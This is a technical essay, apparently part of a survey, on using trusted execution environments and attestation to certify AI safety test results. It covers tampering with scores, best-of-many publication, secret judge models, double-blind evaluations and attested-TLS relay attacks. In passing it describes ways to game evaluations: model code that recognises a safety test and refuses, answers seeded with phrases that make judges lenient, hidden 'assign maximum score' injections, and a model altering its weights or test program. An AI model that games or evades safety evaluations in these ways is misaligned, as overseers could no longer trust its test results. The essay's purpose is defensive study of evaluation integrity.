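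An attested key also reveals less about when a test took place, because the report dates from when the controller started. Akkus and Rimac make a nonce or timestamp in the signed record optional, but a safety certificate should require one. For a test that runs for an hour and yields one score, direct binding seems better, since an extra report takes only about a second. Attested keys suit services that sign every answer of a live system. Bicakci's design for grant evaluation is a compromise in which the enclave creates a new key for each session.

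### Changing the score, the model and the checker

An invented certificate with direct binding shows what each check does. Its record contains the following values, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model hash | 7c1e… |
| Test hash | b902… |
| Settings hash | 44da… |
| Result | 12 unsafe answers in 500 |
| Nonce | e05b… |

The attestation report contains *d* and the checker's measurement, 91f3…. The relying party got the hashes of the model, test and settings from their owners. An independent auditor has rebuilt the checker and obtained the reference value 91f3….

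If the developer changes 12 to 2 after the test, the *d* that the relying party recomputes from the record won't match the one in the report. If the developer also writes the new *d* into the report, the chip's signature will no longer verify.

Suppose the developer doesn't alter the score but loads a more cautious model, with the hash 3ab8…, before the test. The checker records 3ab8…, so the signature verifies and *d* matches. The relying party can detect the swap only by comparing 3ab8… with the expected 7c1e…. If the developer edited the record to show 7c1e…, *d* would no longer match.

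Finally, suppose the host replaces the checker with a version that counts doubtful answers as safe. The model and the questions are still the correct ones, and the record shows 2 unsafe answers. Only the measurement, now 5d60…, doesn't match.

| Change | Chip's signature | *d* recomputed from the record | Model hash | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score edited after the test | Verifies | Fails | Matches | Matches |
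| Different model loaded | Verifies | Matches | Fails | Matches |
| Checker replaced | Verifies | Matches | Matches | Fails |

Replacing the checker is the most dangerous of these changes, because the checker writes the record. A malicious checker could enter 7c1e… without loading any model. If the relying party has no reference value for the checker, or got one from the host, it cannot trust the other entries in the record.

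A certificate that passes every check still describes only one run. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that binding ties an outcome to an attested machine but does not show that no other outcome was possible. With random sampling, a second run on the same questions can give a different score. To make a run repeatable, the record would have to include the sampling settings and the random-number generator's starting state.

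### Certifying tests of large language models

Laminator inherits SGX's limits on memory and GPU use. Chantasantitam and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Laminator, therefore built PAL\*M on a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. They tried it with three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B.

For an evaluation, PAL\*M hashes the model, the test set, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. These hashes, the GPU's attestation report, the name of the operation and the initiator's nonce or timestamp together determine the contents of REPORTDATA. The tokenizer matters because changing it alters what the model reads even if the weights stay the same. PAL\*M's definition of an evaluation has no separate entry for sampling settings or standing instructions, so a safety certificate would have to fix these in the measured software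 or add them to the inputs.

PAL\*M can also certify that one model was made by fine-tuning or compressing another. This helps with the compressed Llama from the opening case, whose hash has no visible connection to the original's. A certificate of compression links the two hashes, but it doesn't show that the original's safety score applies to the compressed model, because compression can change how a model behaves.

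#### Hashing data in random order

For datasets that a program reads from disk in random order, PAL\*M needs a hash that does not depend on the order, and it uses an incremental multiset hash. The system hashes each record *r*ᵢ together with its position *i*, treats the hashes as numbers, multiplies them, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

MSH = h(*r*₁ ‖ 1) × h(*r*₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(*r*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*.

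If *q* = 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 20 and 33, the product of the hashes is 4,620 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 75 when divided by *q*. If the host replaces the third record with one whose hash is 50, the product becomes 7,000 and the remainder becomes 31. An attacker would soon find a false record that also gives 75 with such a small prime, so PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime.

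Each hash includes the record's position so that the host can't reorder the records undetected. Without positions, the host could swap records 1 and 2 and the product of the hashes would stay the same. The host would then control the order of the training data, which can affect properties such as the model's fairness. With positions included, the swapped records produce the hashes of *r*₂ ‖ 1 and *r*₁ ‖ 2, and the product changes.

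The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For a test that draws a few hundred questions from a larger pool, PAL\*M suggests a Merkle tree, which transparency logs also use. Published datasets usually come with an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also certify that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash were computed from the same data.

#### What the measurements cost

Multiset hashing takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program then does with the record, so it takes up a larger share of the running time for quick operations than for slow ones. Measuring data from disk took up 2.3% or less of the time for fine-tuning and 5.6% for training a small model, but 42.5% for computing simple statistics over a large collection of books. When the test set fitted in protected memory, the overhead was 0.1% to 2.5%.

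The researchers give a headline figure of less than 11% for common operations, but two of their own results are slightly higher. Measurement took 11.2% of the total time when Llama answered a multiple-choice test read from disk, and 11.4% in a chat session of 50 questions. Both jobs took roughly 13% longer than the same work without measurement.

In the chat session, most of the extra time went into hashing the model, which took about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes. At that speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take half an hour, which is acceptable for a long test but too long to repeat for every short one.

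#### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They wrote rules for what each party may do and stated the properties they wanted. Tamarin then examined every possible sequence of steps, including those where an attacker reads, blocks or alters messages on untrusted connections. The researchers modelled four cases, with data in memory or on disk and outputs either public or secret. In all four, Tamarin confirmed that a verifier accepts a report only if the genuine quoting enclave signed it and the output came from the stated operation on the stated inputs.

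The proof covers only the protocol, so it would not reveal programming errors like those in WhatsApp's software. It treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit. The Tamarin proof also assumes that equal multiset hashes mean equal inputs, which the researchers argued for by hand.

An attacker can easily guess a score from its hash, since a test of 500 prompts has only 501 possible counts of unsafe answers. The proof that outputs stay secret doesn't account for this, because its model assumes that an attacker who sees only the hash of an output never learns the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which describes a similar set of attestations, also states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. This is true of model weights but not of scores. To hide a score, the program has to hash it together with a long secret random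 number.

PAL\*M's threat model assumes that the processor, the TDX module and the H100 work as their makers describe. It excludes side channels and physical attacks, so it does not cover a developer who tests a model in its own data centre and is willing to tamper with the machines. It also excludes denial of service, which means a host can stop any run. This matters when a developer can choose which results to publish.

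### A secret model as judge

Many safety tests need a second model to grade the answers, because simple rules cannot determine whether a reply is harmful. The assessor may want to keep this judge secret, since a developer who has it could train a model to score well with it. Bicakci proposes a solution to the same problem in grant review, extending Schnabl and colleagues' audits. In his design, a public agency uses a language model to help score proposals, and keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot write their proposals to suit them. Bicakci has not reported a working system or any measurements.

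The agency begins by signing a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes it in a transparency log. Nobody can read the rubric from its hash, but the agency can no longer switch to another rubric after seeing a proposal. When a proposal arrives, the system hashes the original file, removes hidden content, and hashes the cleaned text. The enclave checks the cleaned text against the second hash, adds the rubric, and runs the judge. It then assembles the evidence

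*E* = {H(original), H(cleaned text), H(judge's full input), H(output), measurement, attestation report, timestamp, output}

and signs it. An auditor can later confirm that the approved judge and rubric produced the output, that the applicant's original file is the one the system processed, and that nobody has changed the score.

The cleaning step protects the judge against prompt injection, or instructions hidden in the text it reads. An applicant might write "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. A safety judge faces a similar risk because the model under test writes the text that the judge grades. A developer could train that model to include phrases that make judges lenient. Bicakci's system records any suspicious text it detects, although he acknowledges that fixed rules cannot catch every trick.

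His cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so an auditor who wants to check the cleaning has to obtain the original file and repeat it. In a safety test, it would be better to run the cleaning program inside the enclave. The measurement would then cover the cleaning code, and the model's answers would not have to leave protected memory.

Hashes show that the assessor used the same judge throughout, but not that the judge is good. An independent party has to examine the judge and vouch for its hash. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator or standards body to keep it.

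Akkus and Rimac's system could reduce how much readers have to take on trust. It requires public test code but accepts confidential inputs, so a public program could load the judge's weights and instructions as secret data. Readers could then inspect how the program selects questions, calls the judge and counts verdicts, and would need an auditor only for the judge.

### Publishing the certificate

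A developer that keeps certificates on its own website can quietly remove an unfavourable one. A transparency log makes the removal detectable. Bicakci recommends the design behind Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' key certificates. This design arranges the records in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator then signs the root.

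Suppose a log has eight records with the hashes *H*₁ to *H*₈, and a reader wants to confirm that it contains record 3. The operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: *H*₄, *H*₁₂ (for records 1 and 2) and *H*₅₋₈ (for records 5 to 8). The reader hashes record 3 to get *H*₃ and computes

*H*₃₄ = H(*H*₃ ‖ *H*₄), *H*₁₋₄ = H(*H*₁₂ ‖ *H*₃₄), root = H(*H*₁₋₄ ‖ *H*₅₋₈).

If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the log. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log and needs only 20 hashes for a million records. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. An operator that has deleted or altered a record cannot produce one.

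The operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. It might show regulators a complete log and customers one without the bad results. Each log would be internally consistent, so readers or independent monitors have to compare the signed roots they received to detect this.

A general standard for such logs appeared in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SCITT. Bortzmeyer (2026), in a commentary on the standard, calls it strongly inspired by Certificate Transparency. An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Readers can use the receipt to check the entry without contacting the service. A result certificate fits this scheme well because it is a signed statement by one issuer about one model.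 The common programming interface was less mature, and *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) still labelled it a draft in May.

A receipt proves that a statement is in the log, but not that the statement is true. For that, the service would have to check the attestation report before accepting a certificate, or readers would have to check it themselves.

Another standard, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), defines a format for the evidence. It gives common names to items such as the nonce, the device's identity, its software measurements and whether debugging is on, so that a verifier does not have to interpret each vendor's layout. EAT has no standard field for a safety score, so the parties would have to agree on one. Work on connecting EAT to AI systems is at an early stage. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes a way to translate its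 records into an EAT-based format for verdicts, but calls the translation provisional until someone has tested it on a real verifier's output.

Readers also need to know whose model a hash refers to. A developer can show this by signing a manifest that lists the name and hash of every file in the model. The result certificate then includes the manifest's hash. Listing the names prevents the renaming trick that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's software. Akkus and Rimac note that the machine-learning field is already adopting "bills of materials", lists of a model's components that owners supply and digitally sign.

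### Expiry and withdrawal

A signature does not expire on its own, so a certificate from 2026 may still verify in 2036, when the test is obsolete and its questions have leaked. The issuer should therefore put a meaningful expiry date in the signed record. An example in the documentation of Phala, a company that runs AI services in TEEs, includes an expiry field for the service's signing keys. The field is set to 18446744073709551615, the largest number that 64 bits can hold, so the keys in the example never expire.

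Researchers may discover at any time that a firmware version has a flaw that lets hosts obtain false attestation reports. Each report identifies the firmware version, so anyone can search the log for the affected certificates. Nobody can delete them because the log is append-only, so the issuer adds a statement withdrawing them. Readers have to look for this statement, because the old certificates and their receipts still verify. A reader who checks them offline will not learn of the withdrawal.

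The log also helps to decide which of the affected certificates still deserve some trust. An attacker who extracts a signing key in June can backdate a report to March, but cannot insert it among the log's March entries without breaking the consistency proofs. A certificate that entered the log in March is therefore less suspect than one that appeared in July, though it could still be forged, because an attacker may have known of the flaw before the researchers did. The safest response is to repeat the test on updated hardware. The assessor should therefore keep the test files, and the developer should keep the model. Matching hashes will show that the second test used the same files and model.

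### Publishing only the best run

A log of finished results does not stop a developer from running a test many times and publishing the best score. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of all prompts, and each run draws 500 fresh prompts at random. A run will produce 15 unsafe answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that a run has at most *k* unsafe answers, the expected number in the best of 20 runs is

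(1 − *F*(0))²⁰ + (1 − *F*(1))²⁰ + (1 − *F*(2))²⁰ + … ≈ 8.4.

The developer can therefore expect to publish a rate of about 1.7%, just over half the true rate. If a regulator sets the limit at 2%, the model has an 11% chance of passing in a single run and a 91% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

All 20 certificates would be genuine, with the right model and checker and an accurate count. The extra runs would also be quick. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' trial, Llama translated about 3,000 texts in two hours on one H100. At that pace, 20 runs of 500 answers would take less than seven hours.

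The remedy is to register every run before it starts. The developer or assessor submits a log entry with the hashes of the model, the pool of questions and the settings, along with the checker's measurement and a deadline. The enclave starts the run only after verifying the log's receipt, and it includes the entry's hash in the result certificate. Readers can then look up all the runs registered for a model and see whether each has a published result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* already contains a suitable building block, a signed statement that fixes the inputs before a computation and that later statements refer to. Registration requires publishing such a statement before the run.

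The random choices must be made only after registration. If the developer could choose the number the program uses to select questions, it could try 20 numbers in private and register the one that gave the best result. The number should come from the assessor, or from another source the developer cannot influence, once the entry is in the log. The randomness in the model's answers should be set in the same way.

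Chantasantitam and colleagues consider this kind of selection for single answers. They suggest that verifiers publish nonces with expiry times, so that a developer cannot keep generating answers until it gets a good one. For other operations they recommend timestamps, because the eventual verifier takes no part in the run. But a developer can obtain as many timestamps as it likes, so it could still repeat a randomised safety test and select a favourable result.

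Registration also exposes runs that never finished. A host can switch off a machine when a test seems to be going badly, but machines sometimes fail for innocent reasons. The log's rules could count a run as a failure if it has no result by its deadline, or allow a repeat as long as both entries stay visible. If all 20 results appear, readers can pool the 10,000 answers, which would put the unsafe rate at 3% with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point.

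A developer could still try to avoid the rule by changing a single weight before each run. The model would behave almost identically, but each copy would have a new hash and so would appear to have been tested only once. The log therefore has to group runs by developer and product as well as by hash, and someone has to decide which versions count as the same product.

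## Testing a model when both sides keep secrets

An outside assessor usually tests a commercial model through the developer's API, the online interface that paying customers use, so every question reaches the developer's servers in readable form. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but Trask and colleagues warn that some may still end up in later training data by accident. A model trained on the questions can score better without being any safer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through this kind of access. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked samples from 263 tests.

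The assessor could avoid the leak by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to produce, contain trade secrets, and could be dangerous if misused. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside assessor readable weights of a frontier model just to keep a test secret.

TRUCE, the testing platform that Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, supports five arrangements. They differ in whom the parties have to trust.

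| Arrangement | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|
| The assessor queries the model through an API | The developer, who sees the questions |
| The assessor downloads an open model | The assessor, who runs the test and reports the score |
| A third party receives the model and the questions | The third party, who sees both |
| An enclave receives the model and the questions | The chip maker and the authors of the enclave's software |
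| Developer and assessor compute jointly on encrypted data | Nobody with the other side's secrets, although the fastest methods assume that both follow the protocol |

### Attested key release

An enclave solves the problem only if each side checks what is running in it before giving up any secrets. In attested key release, each party encrypts its files with its own key and gives the enclave that key only after verifying the attestation report. A test with a developer *D* and an assessor *A* goes as follows.

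1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key *K*_D, and the assessor encrypts the questions with *K*_A. Both upload the encrypted files to the host, who cannot read them.
2. The host starts the enclave. The software inside generates a key pair, *sk*_E and *pk*_E, and keeps *sk*_E in protected memory.
3. Each party sends a nonce, *n*_D or *n*_A. The enclave requests an attestation report with H(*pk*_E ‖ *n*_D ‖ *n*_A) in its free field.
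4. Each party checks the report for itself, including the evidence from the GPU. A party that finds a fault can walk away, having revealed nothing.
5. The developer sends Enc(*pk*_E, *K*_D) and the assessor sends Enc(*pk*_E, *K*_A). Only the holder of *sk*_E can decrypt these messages.
6. The enclave recovers both keys, decrypts the files, hashes them for the result certificate, and runs the test.
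7. It releases the output that the parties agreed on, usually an aggregate score, and shuts down. The processor destroys the key that encrypted the enclave's memory, so whatever remains there is unreadable.

The parties send keys in step 5 because keys are small. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, whereas a large model can take hours to upload. The developer can upload the model days in advance.

Both sides have to agree on the enclave's software beforehand, since it determines what leaves the enclave in step 7. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. A short public program can take both balances, output which person is richer and shut down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks its measurement and sends their balance. A safety test is harder to arrange because the code itself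 may contain secrets, such as the developer's method of running the model or the assessor's method of grading.

### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out such a test in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute as the assessor and Anthropic as the developer. The enclave held GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and five rows of test data from CAMEL Biology, a public collection of biology questions and answers. The partners used this public material to rehearse a test in which both the model and the questions would be secret.

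*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that both parties had to approve every computation and that the enclave produced certificates showing it had run only approved code. Once the model and the data were in place, the run took less than two hours. The arrangement protected the institute's questions, but Anthropic could still learn its method by reading the test code.

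Beers and Toner concluded that the foundational research problems were solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. The pilot used only five rows of data and a small model, so it provided little evidence about that engineering. Trask and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the pilot, later wrote that it had not achieved the main goal of protecting two organisations' proprietary assets.

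### Double Blind Evals

Trask and colleagues describe a 2026 deployment in which both sides kept real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. The industry body MLCommons worked with AVERI, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, on one test. Its questions came from a reserve of MLCommons's AILuminate safety test that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

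The enclave was a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. It ran PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on other people's data, alongside Google's software for serving Gemini. In the published procedure, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side then requests attestation and may upload a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real one. The weights and prompts travel through encrypted connections tied to a key in the attestation report. PySyft runs the code only when both parties have approved it, and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

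#### An allow-list for hidden code

Each side relies on an allow-list to approve code that it cannot fully read. The code's owner blacks out the secret parts, which may call only functions on the list. A tool called syft-restrict confirms to the other side that these parts call no other functions. For example, the list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that starts a network server. If none of the permitted functions can send data out of the enclave, a program made only of those functions cannot either.

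The allow-list limits where data can go but not what the hidden code computes, so it protects secrets better than it protects the test result. A developer's hidden code could recognise a safety test and return a polite refusal to every question, using only arithmetic. An assessor's hidden grading code could encode pieces of the model's weights in the score.

The deployment also did not fully apply the allow-list. Gemini's software contains proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones was too large a task for the project, so nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code that ran. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

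#### Results and costs

Trask and colleagues publish no safety score, number of prompts or running time for either test. They report instead that several organisations agreed to put valuable secrets into one machine and completed the procedure. They believe this is the first time that one organisation's frontier-class weights have been evaluated with another's closed test while each side kept its material secret from the other.

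The paper's diagram shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave. In the AILuminate test, however, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff judged them. This kept the prompts from Google as intended, but an enclave cannot certify grades that people assign after the data has left it. A certificate from such a run could cover the model, the prompts and the answers. It could cover the score only if the grading also happened inside the enclave, for instance with a secret judge model of the kind Bicakci proposes.

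Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They call these the main bottleneck but don't give hours or costs. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make attestation as effortless as the padlock symbol in a web browser. Standard contracts would also help, but they would not stop a developer from refusing a research question. Beers and Toner note that model owners could refuse any question in OpenMined's deployments up to then, and they suggest laws that compel access for important research.

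### Google as developer, host and verifier

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave's guarantees. Their deployment is a hard test of this argument because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, published the reference values for the operating system, and signed and verified the attestation report. Each participant was meant to verify the report without relying on a central service, but in practice AVERI relied on Google's service.

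Google could in principle have cheated without Intel's help, though nothing suggests that it did. Its verification service could have approved a machine with no memory protection, and AVERI would have received the same favourable verdict as for a genuine enclave. AVERI could guard against this by obtaining the original reports and checking Intel's and Nvidia's signatures itself. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement requires more trust in Google and plan to revisit it.

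Even with independent verification, outsiders could not fully check the software. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical file and compare the hashes. Others therefore have to trust Google, or those who validated the process, that the measured system was built from the public source. Google could reduce this reliance on trust by keeping the signatures in a separate file, so that others could rebuild everything else.

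These weaknesses mostly affect the assessor, whose prompts were at risk from a dishonest host. Google's weights were already on its own machines. The deployment still protected the prompts better than an ordinary API test, in which they can end up in a log or training set by accident. Here, someone at Google would have had to subvert the system deliberately, so it protects reasonably well against accidents but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

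A cloud that neither party owns would divide the risk more evenly. The developer would then have to entrust its weights to an enclave on someone else's machines, just as AVERI entrusted its prompts to one on Google's machines. Developers may refuse because leaked weights would harm them far more than leaked prompts would harm an assessor.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help in testing advanced models for hacking skills. They suggest that if a model altered its weights or the test program, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the run would stop. An ordinary launch measurement would not detect such a change, because it stays the same after launch. The enclave would need additional software that keeps checking the enclave's memory and that the model cannot alter.

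### Measured costs and unseen questions

Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%, which is Nvidia's own figure. Rajore and colleagues measured the effect of confidential mode on an H100. They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange encrypted data and neither sees the other's. The table gives the average time per sample.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Overhead | Multi-party computation |
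|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 18% | 1.3 s |
| Airavata (language) | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 2% | 12.2 s |
| Llama-2 7B (language) | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 1% | 12.3 s |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 5% | 0.3 s |

The 5% figure is plausible for the large language models. It is too low for BERT, a small model that finishes each sample so quickly that fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the running time. The averages come from only ten samples per model and exclude loading and attestation time. At these speeds, Llama would complete the full test of 5,153 samples in under five minutes in the enclave, compared with more than 17 hours using multi-party computation. Multi-party computation would also move about 199 terabytes of data between the two machines.

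Relying parties also cannot see whether secret questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor examine a random sample, though this reveals the sampled questions to the auditor. If only a share α of the questions is sound, the probability that *k* randomly chosen questions all pass is roughly α^*k*. With α = 0.95 and *k* = 100, this is 0.6%, so a clean sample of 100 is good evidence that at least 95% of the test is sound.

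A dishonest assessor could replace bad questions after learning which ones the auditor had picked. To prevent this, the assessor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each question, which hides the question until the assessor reveals it and prevents the assessor from changing it. The enclave can then check the questions it receives against the same commitments, so the assessor cannot show the auditor a good test and run a poor one.

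ManaTEE, an open-source system that began at TikTok in 2024, needs less secrecy because both sides agree on the test script and only the model stays hidden. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe signing the results inside the TEE, together with a nonce and hashes of the model and the script. In their example, the nonce field holds the model's hash, which is the same in every run and so cannot by itself show that a result is new. They give no speed measurements. They claim that even a malicious script cannot extract the model, but this is true only if the script's output is too limited to carry it.

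### What the output reveals

An enclave protects data during the test, but the agreed output leaves the enclave, and any useful output reveals something about the model or the questions. Written answers reveal the most. A refusal often repeats the request, so a developer that received the answers could reconstruct many of the questions. An assessor that received a very large number of answers could train a cheaper model to imitate the original.

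The size of the output limits how much information it can carry. A count of unsafe answers in 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits. A list of 500 verdicts can carry 500 bits, and 500 written answers can carry several million. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, amount to 128 billion bits, so a dishonest test program could not leak them through a few scores. A short secret is less safe, because a program that disguised about 9 bits of a 256-bit encryption key as a score each time would need only 29 runs to leak the whole key.

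The parties can reduce this risk by reviewing the test program, limiting the number of runs and fixing the format of the output. Unnecessary decimal places in a score can carry hidden data. Error messages and log files are also outputs, and if the program prints the question that caused a failure, anyone who reads the log will see that question.

Comparing scores can reveal how a model answered a single question, even when the program runs as specified. Suppose a model gives 12 unsafe answers to 500 questions, but 11 when the assessor leaves one question out. If the model's answers do not vary between runs, anyone who sees both counts knows that the missing question drew an unsafe answer. Scores for small categories can also reveal individual results. A developer that sees "2 unsafe answers out of 2" under nerve agents knows to target that topic in its next round of training.

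Differential privacy, which both Beers and Toner and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list among the available tools, limits such inferences by adding random noise. If one question can change a count by at most 1, the enclave can publish

count + noise, with noise drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε.

Adding or removing one question then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 answers, or 0.3 percentage points in a test of 500 questions. That would hardly matter for a model with a 20% failure rate, but it could decide whether a model with a 2.4% failure rate meets a limit of 2%. Each further release weakens the protection, so the parties need a total privacy budget for the whole series of tests.

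This kind of noise protects individual questions, but it does little to stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. The chosen version becomes fitted to the test questions even if the developer never sees them. Assessors should therefore limit how often a developer can use a private test and replace the questions periodically.

### Access to a model's internals

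A model's answers may not reveal some safety problems, such as a dangerous capability that the model does not display during a test or a hidden trigger that no question activates. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing by questions alone to biology without a microscope, and they describe several levels of deeper access. An assessor with partial access might see activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while producing an answer. An assessor with "de facto white-box" access could run any analysis on the model but could not copy its weights.

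An enclave seems well suited to this last arrangement because the assessor's tools can work on the weights inside it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes combining confidential computing with a standard interface that gives assessors analytical signals but not the raw parameters. All output would pass through a controlled exit, which limits how much an assessor can extract. The proposal includes three ways to divide hosting and trust between the parties, because developers will differ in what they accept.

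The exit has to be strict because activations can reveal weights. Many layers of a language model multiply their input by a matrix *W*. If an assessor collects the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, then

*Y* = *WX*, and so *W* = *YX*⁻¹

whenever *X* has an inverse. A layer that takes 4,096 numbers and returns 4,096 gives up its whole matrix after 4,096 suitable inputs. At 2 bytes per number, the outputs come to only 34 megabytes, so a generous limit on data volume would not protect the layer. It would be safer to run the whole analysis inside the enclave and release only a conclusion, such as how often a detector for deceptive reasoning responded. But researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and strict limits make this kind of exploration slow.

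The proposal describes the confidential-computing hardware as ready for production, while the interface for assessors still has to be built and tested. ANSSI, however, considers confidential computing insufficient against a hostile administrator. This disagreement matters here because an assessor's tools access the most valuable part of the model.

### Connections redirected to another machine

Attested key release works only if the secrets go to the enclave that the parties checked. Many products send them over TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange the values *g*^*x* and *g*^*y*. Both sides use these to compute a shared secret *g*^*xy*, and then derive their encryption keys from it. The server also presents a certificate for its public key and signs a record of the handshake with the matching private key. Attested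 TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) showed that a report sent during the handshake does not reliably prove who is at the other end of the connection. Cocos AI, a confidential AI computing platform, is one affected product. Its enclave puts a hash of its public key and the client's nonce in the report. *TLS and TEEs*, by the Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains the attack step by step.

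1. The client opens a connection and sends a nonce. An attacker who controls the host intercepts the message and forwards it to the genuine enclave.
2. The enclave creates a key pair and returns a certificate with a genuine report that covers the public key and the nonce.
3. The attacker, who has managed to extract the matching private key from the enclave, uses it to complete the handshake with the client.
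4. All the client's checks succeed, and it sends its data over a connection that the attacker can read.

This is a relay attack. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry on Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the attacker first has to extract the private key, for example through physical access or a side channel. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but stress that extracting the key requires breaking the enclave's isolation, which is difficult on well-maintained hardware. Sardar and colleagues reply in effect that a key can also leak through a programming error, or because someone supplied it to the enclave from outside.

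A report that contains only the client's nonce is weaker still, because an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine enclave and send back the report without stealing any key. Sardar and colleagues placed Meta's Private Processing in this group. The random number that Meta added after the Trail of Bits audit prevents the reuse of old reports but does not show that the report and the connection belong to the same machine. Trail of Bits did not find this problem, and Miladinovic and colleagues point out that its audit did not use formal methods, which search a model of the protocol for every possible attack.

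#### Why the report cannot cover the final key

Sardar and colleagues used the protocol verifier ProVerif to test seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection, and all seven failed. The most important key encrypts application data, such as the weights. TLS derives it from *g*^*xy* and a record of the handshake up to the server's last message. That record includes the certificate, which contains the report, so a report tied to this key would have to include a value that depends on the report itself. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake can at best cover an earlier key.

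*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a related attack that needs no relay. The paper found that attested TLS protocols check a server's software but not its identity, so an attacker can divert a connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. A single compromised machine therefore endangers every client. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats the two attacks as one flaw, but they need different remedies.

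#### Affected products and fixes

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the affected products and what their makers have done.

| Product | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published its first advisory in March and two on more severe flaws in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's trial software | Archived in July |
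| Contrast, by Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable, according to the researchers |
| Privasys | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed its specification; still vulnerable, according to the researchers |

The list is the assessment of the people who found the flaw, and it comes from a draft that is not an IETF standard. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the research but objects to headlines that declared the whole technology broken. It argues that the fault is in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or in remote attestation itself. That is a fair reading of the relay attack, but secrets already sent through an affected product may have been exposed.

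Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the TLS handshake. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection, and the enclave then produces a report tied to that session's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the enclave, so the report won't match the client's session. The client must not send anything confidential until it has checked the report.

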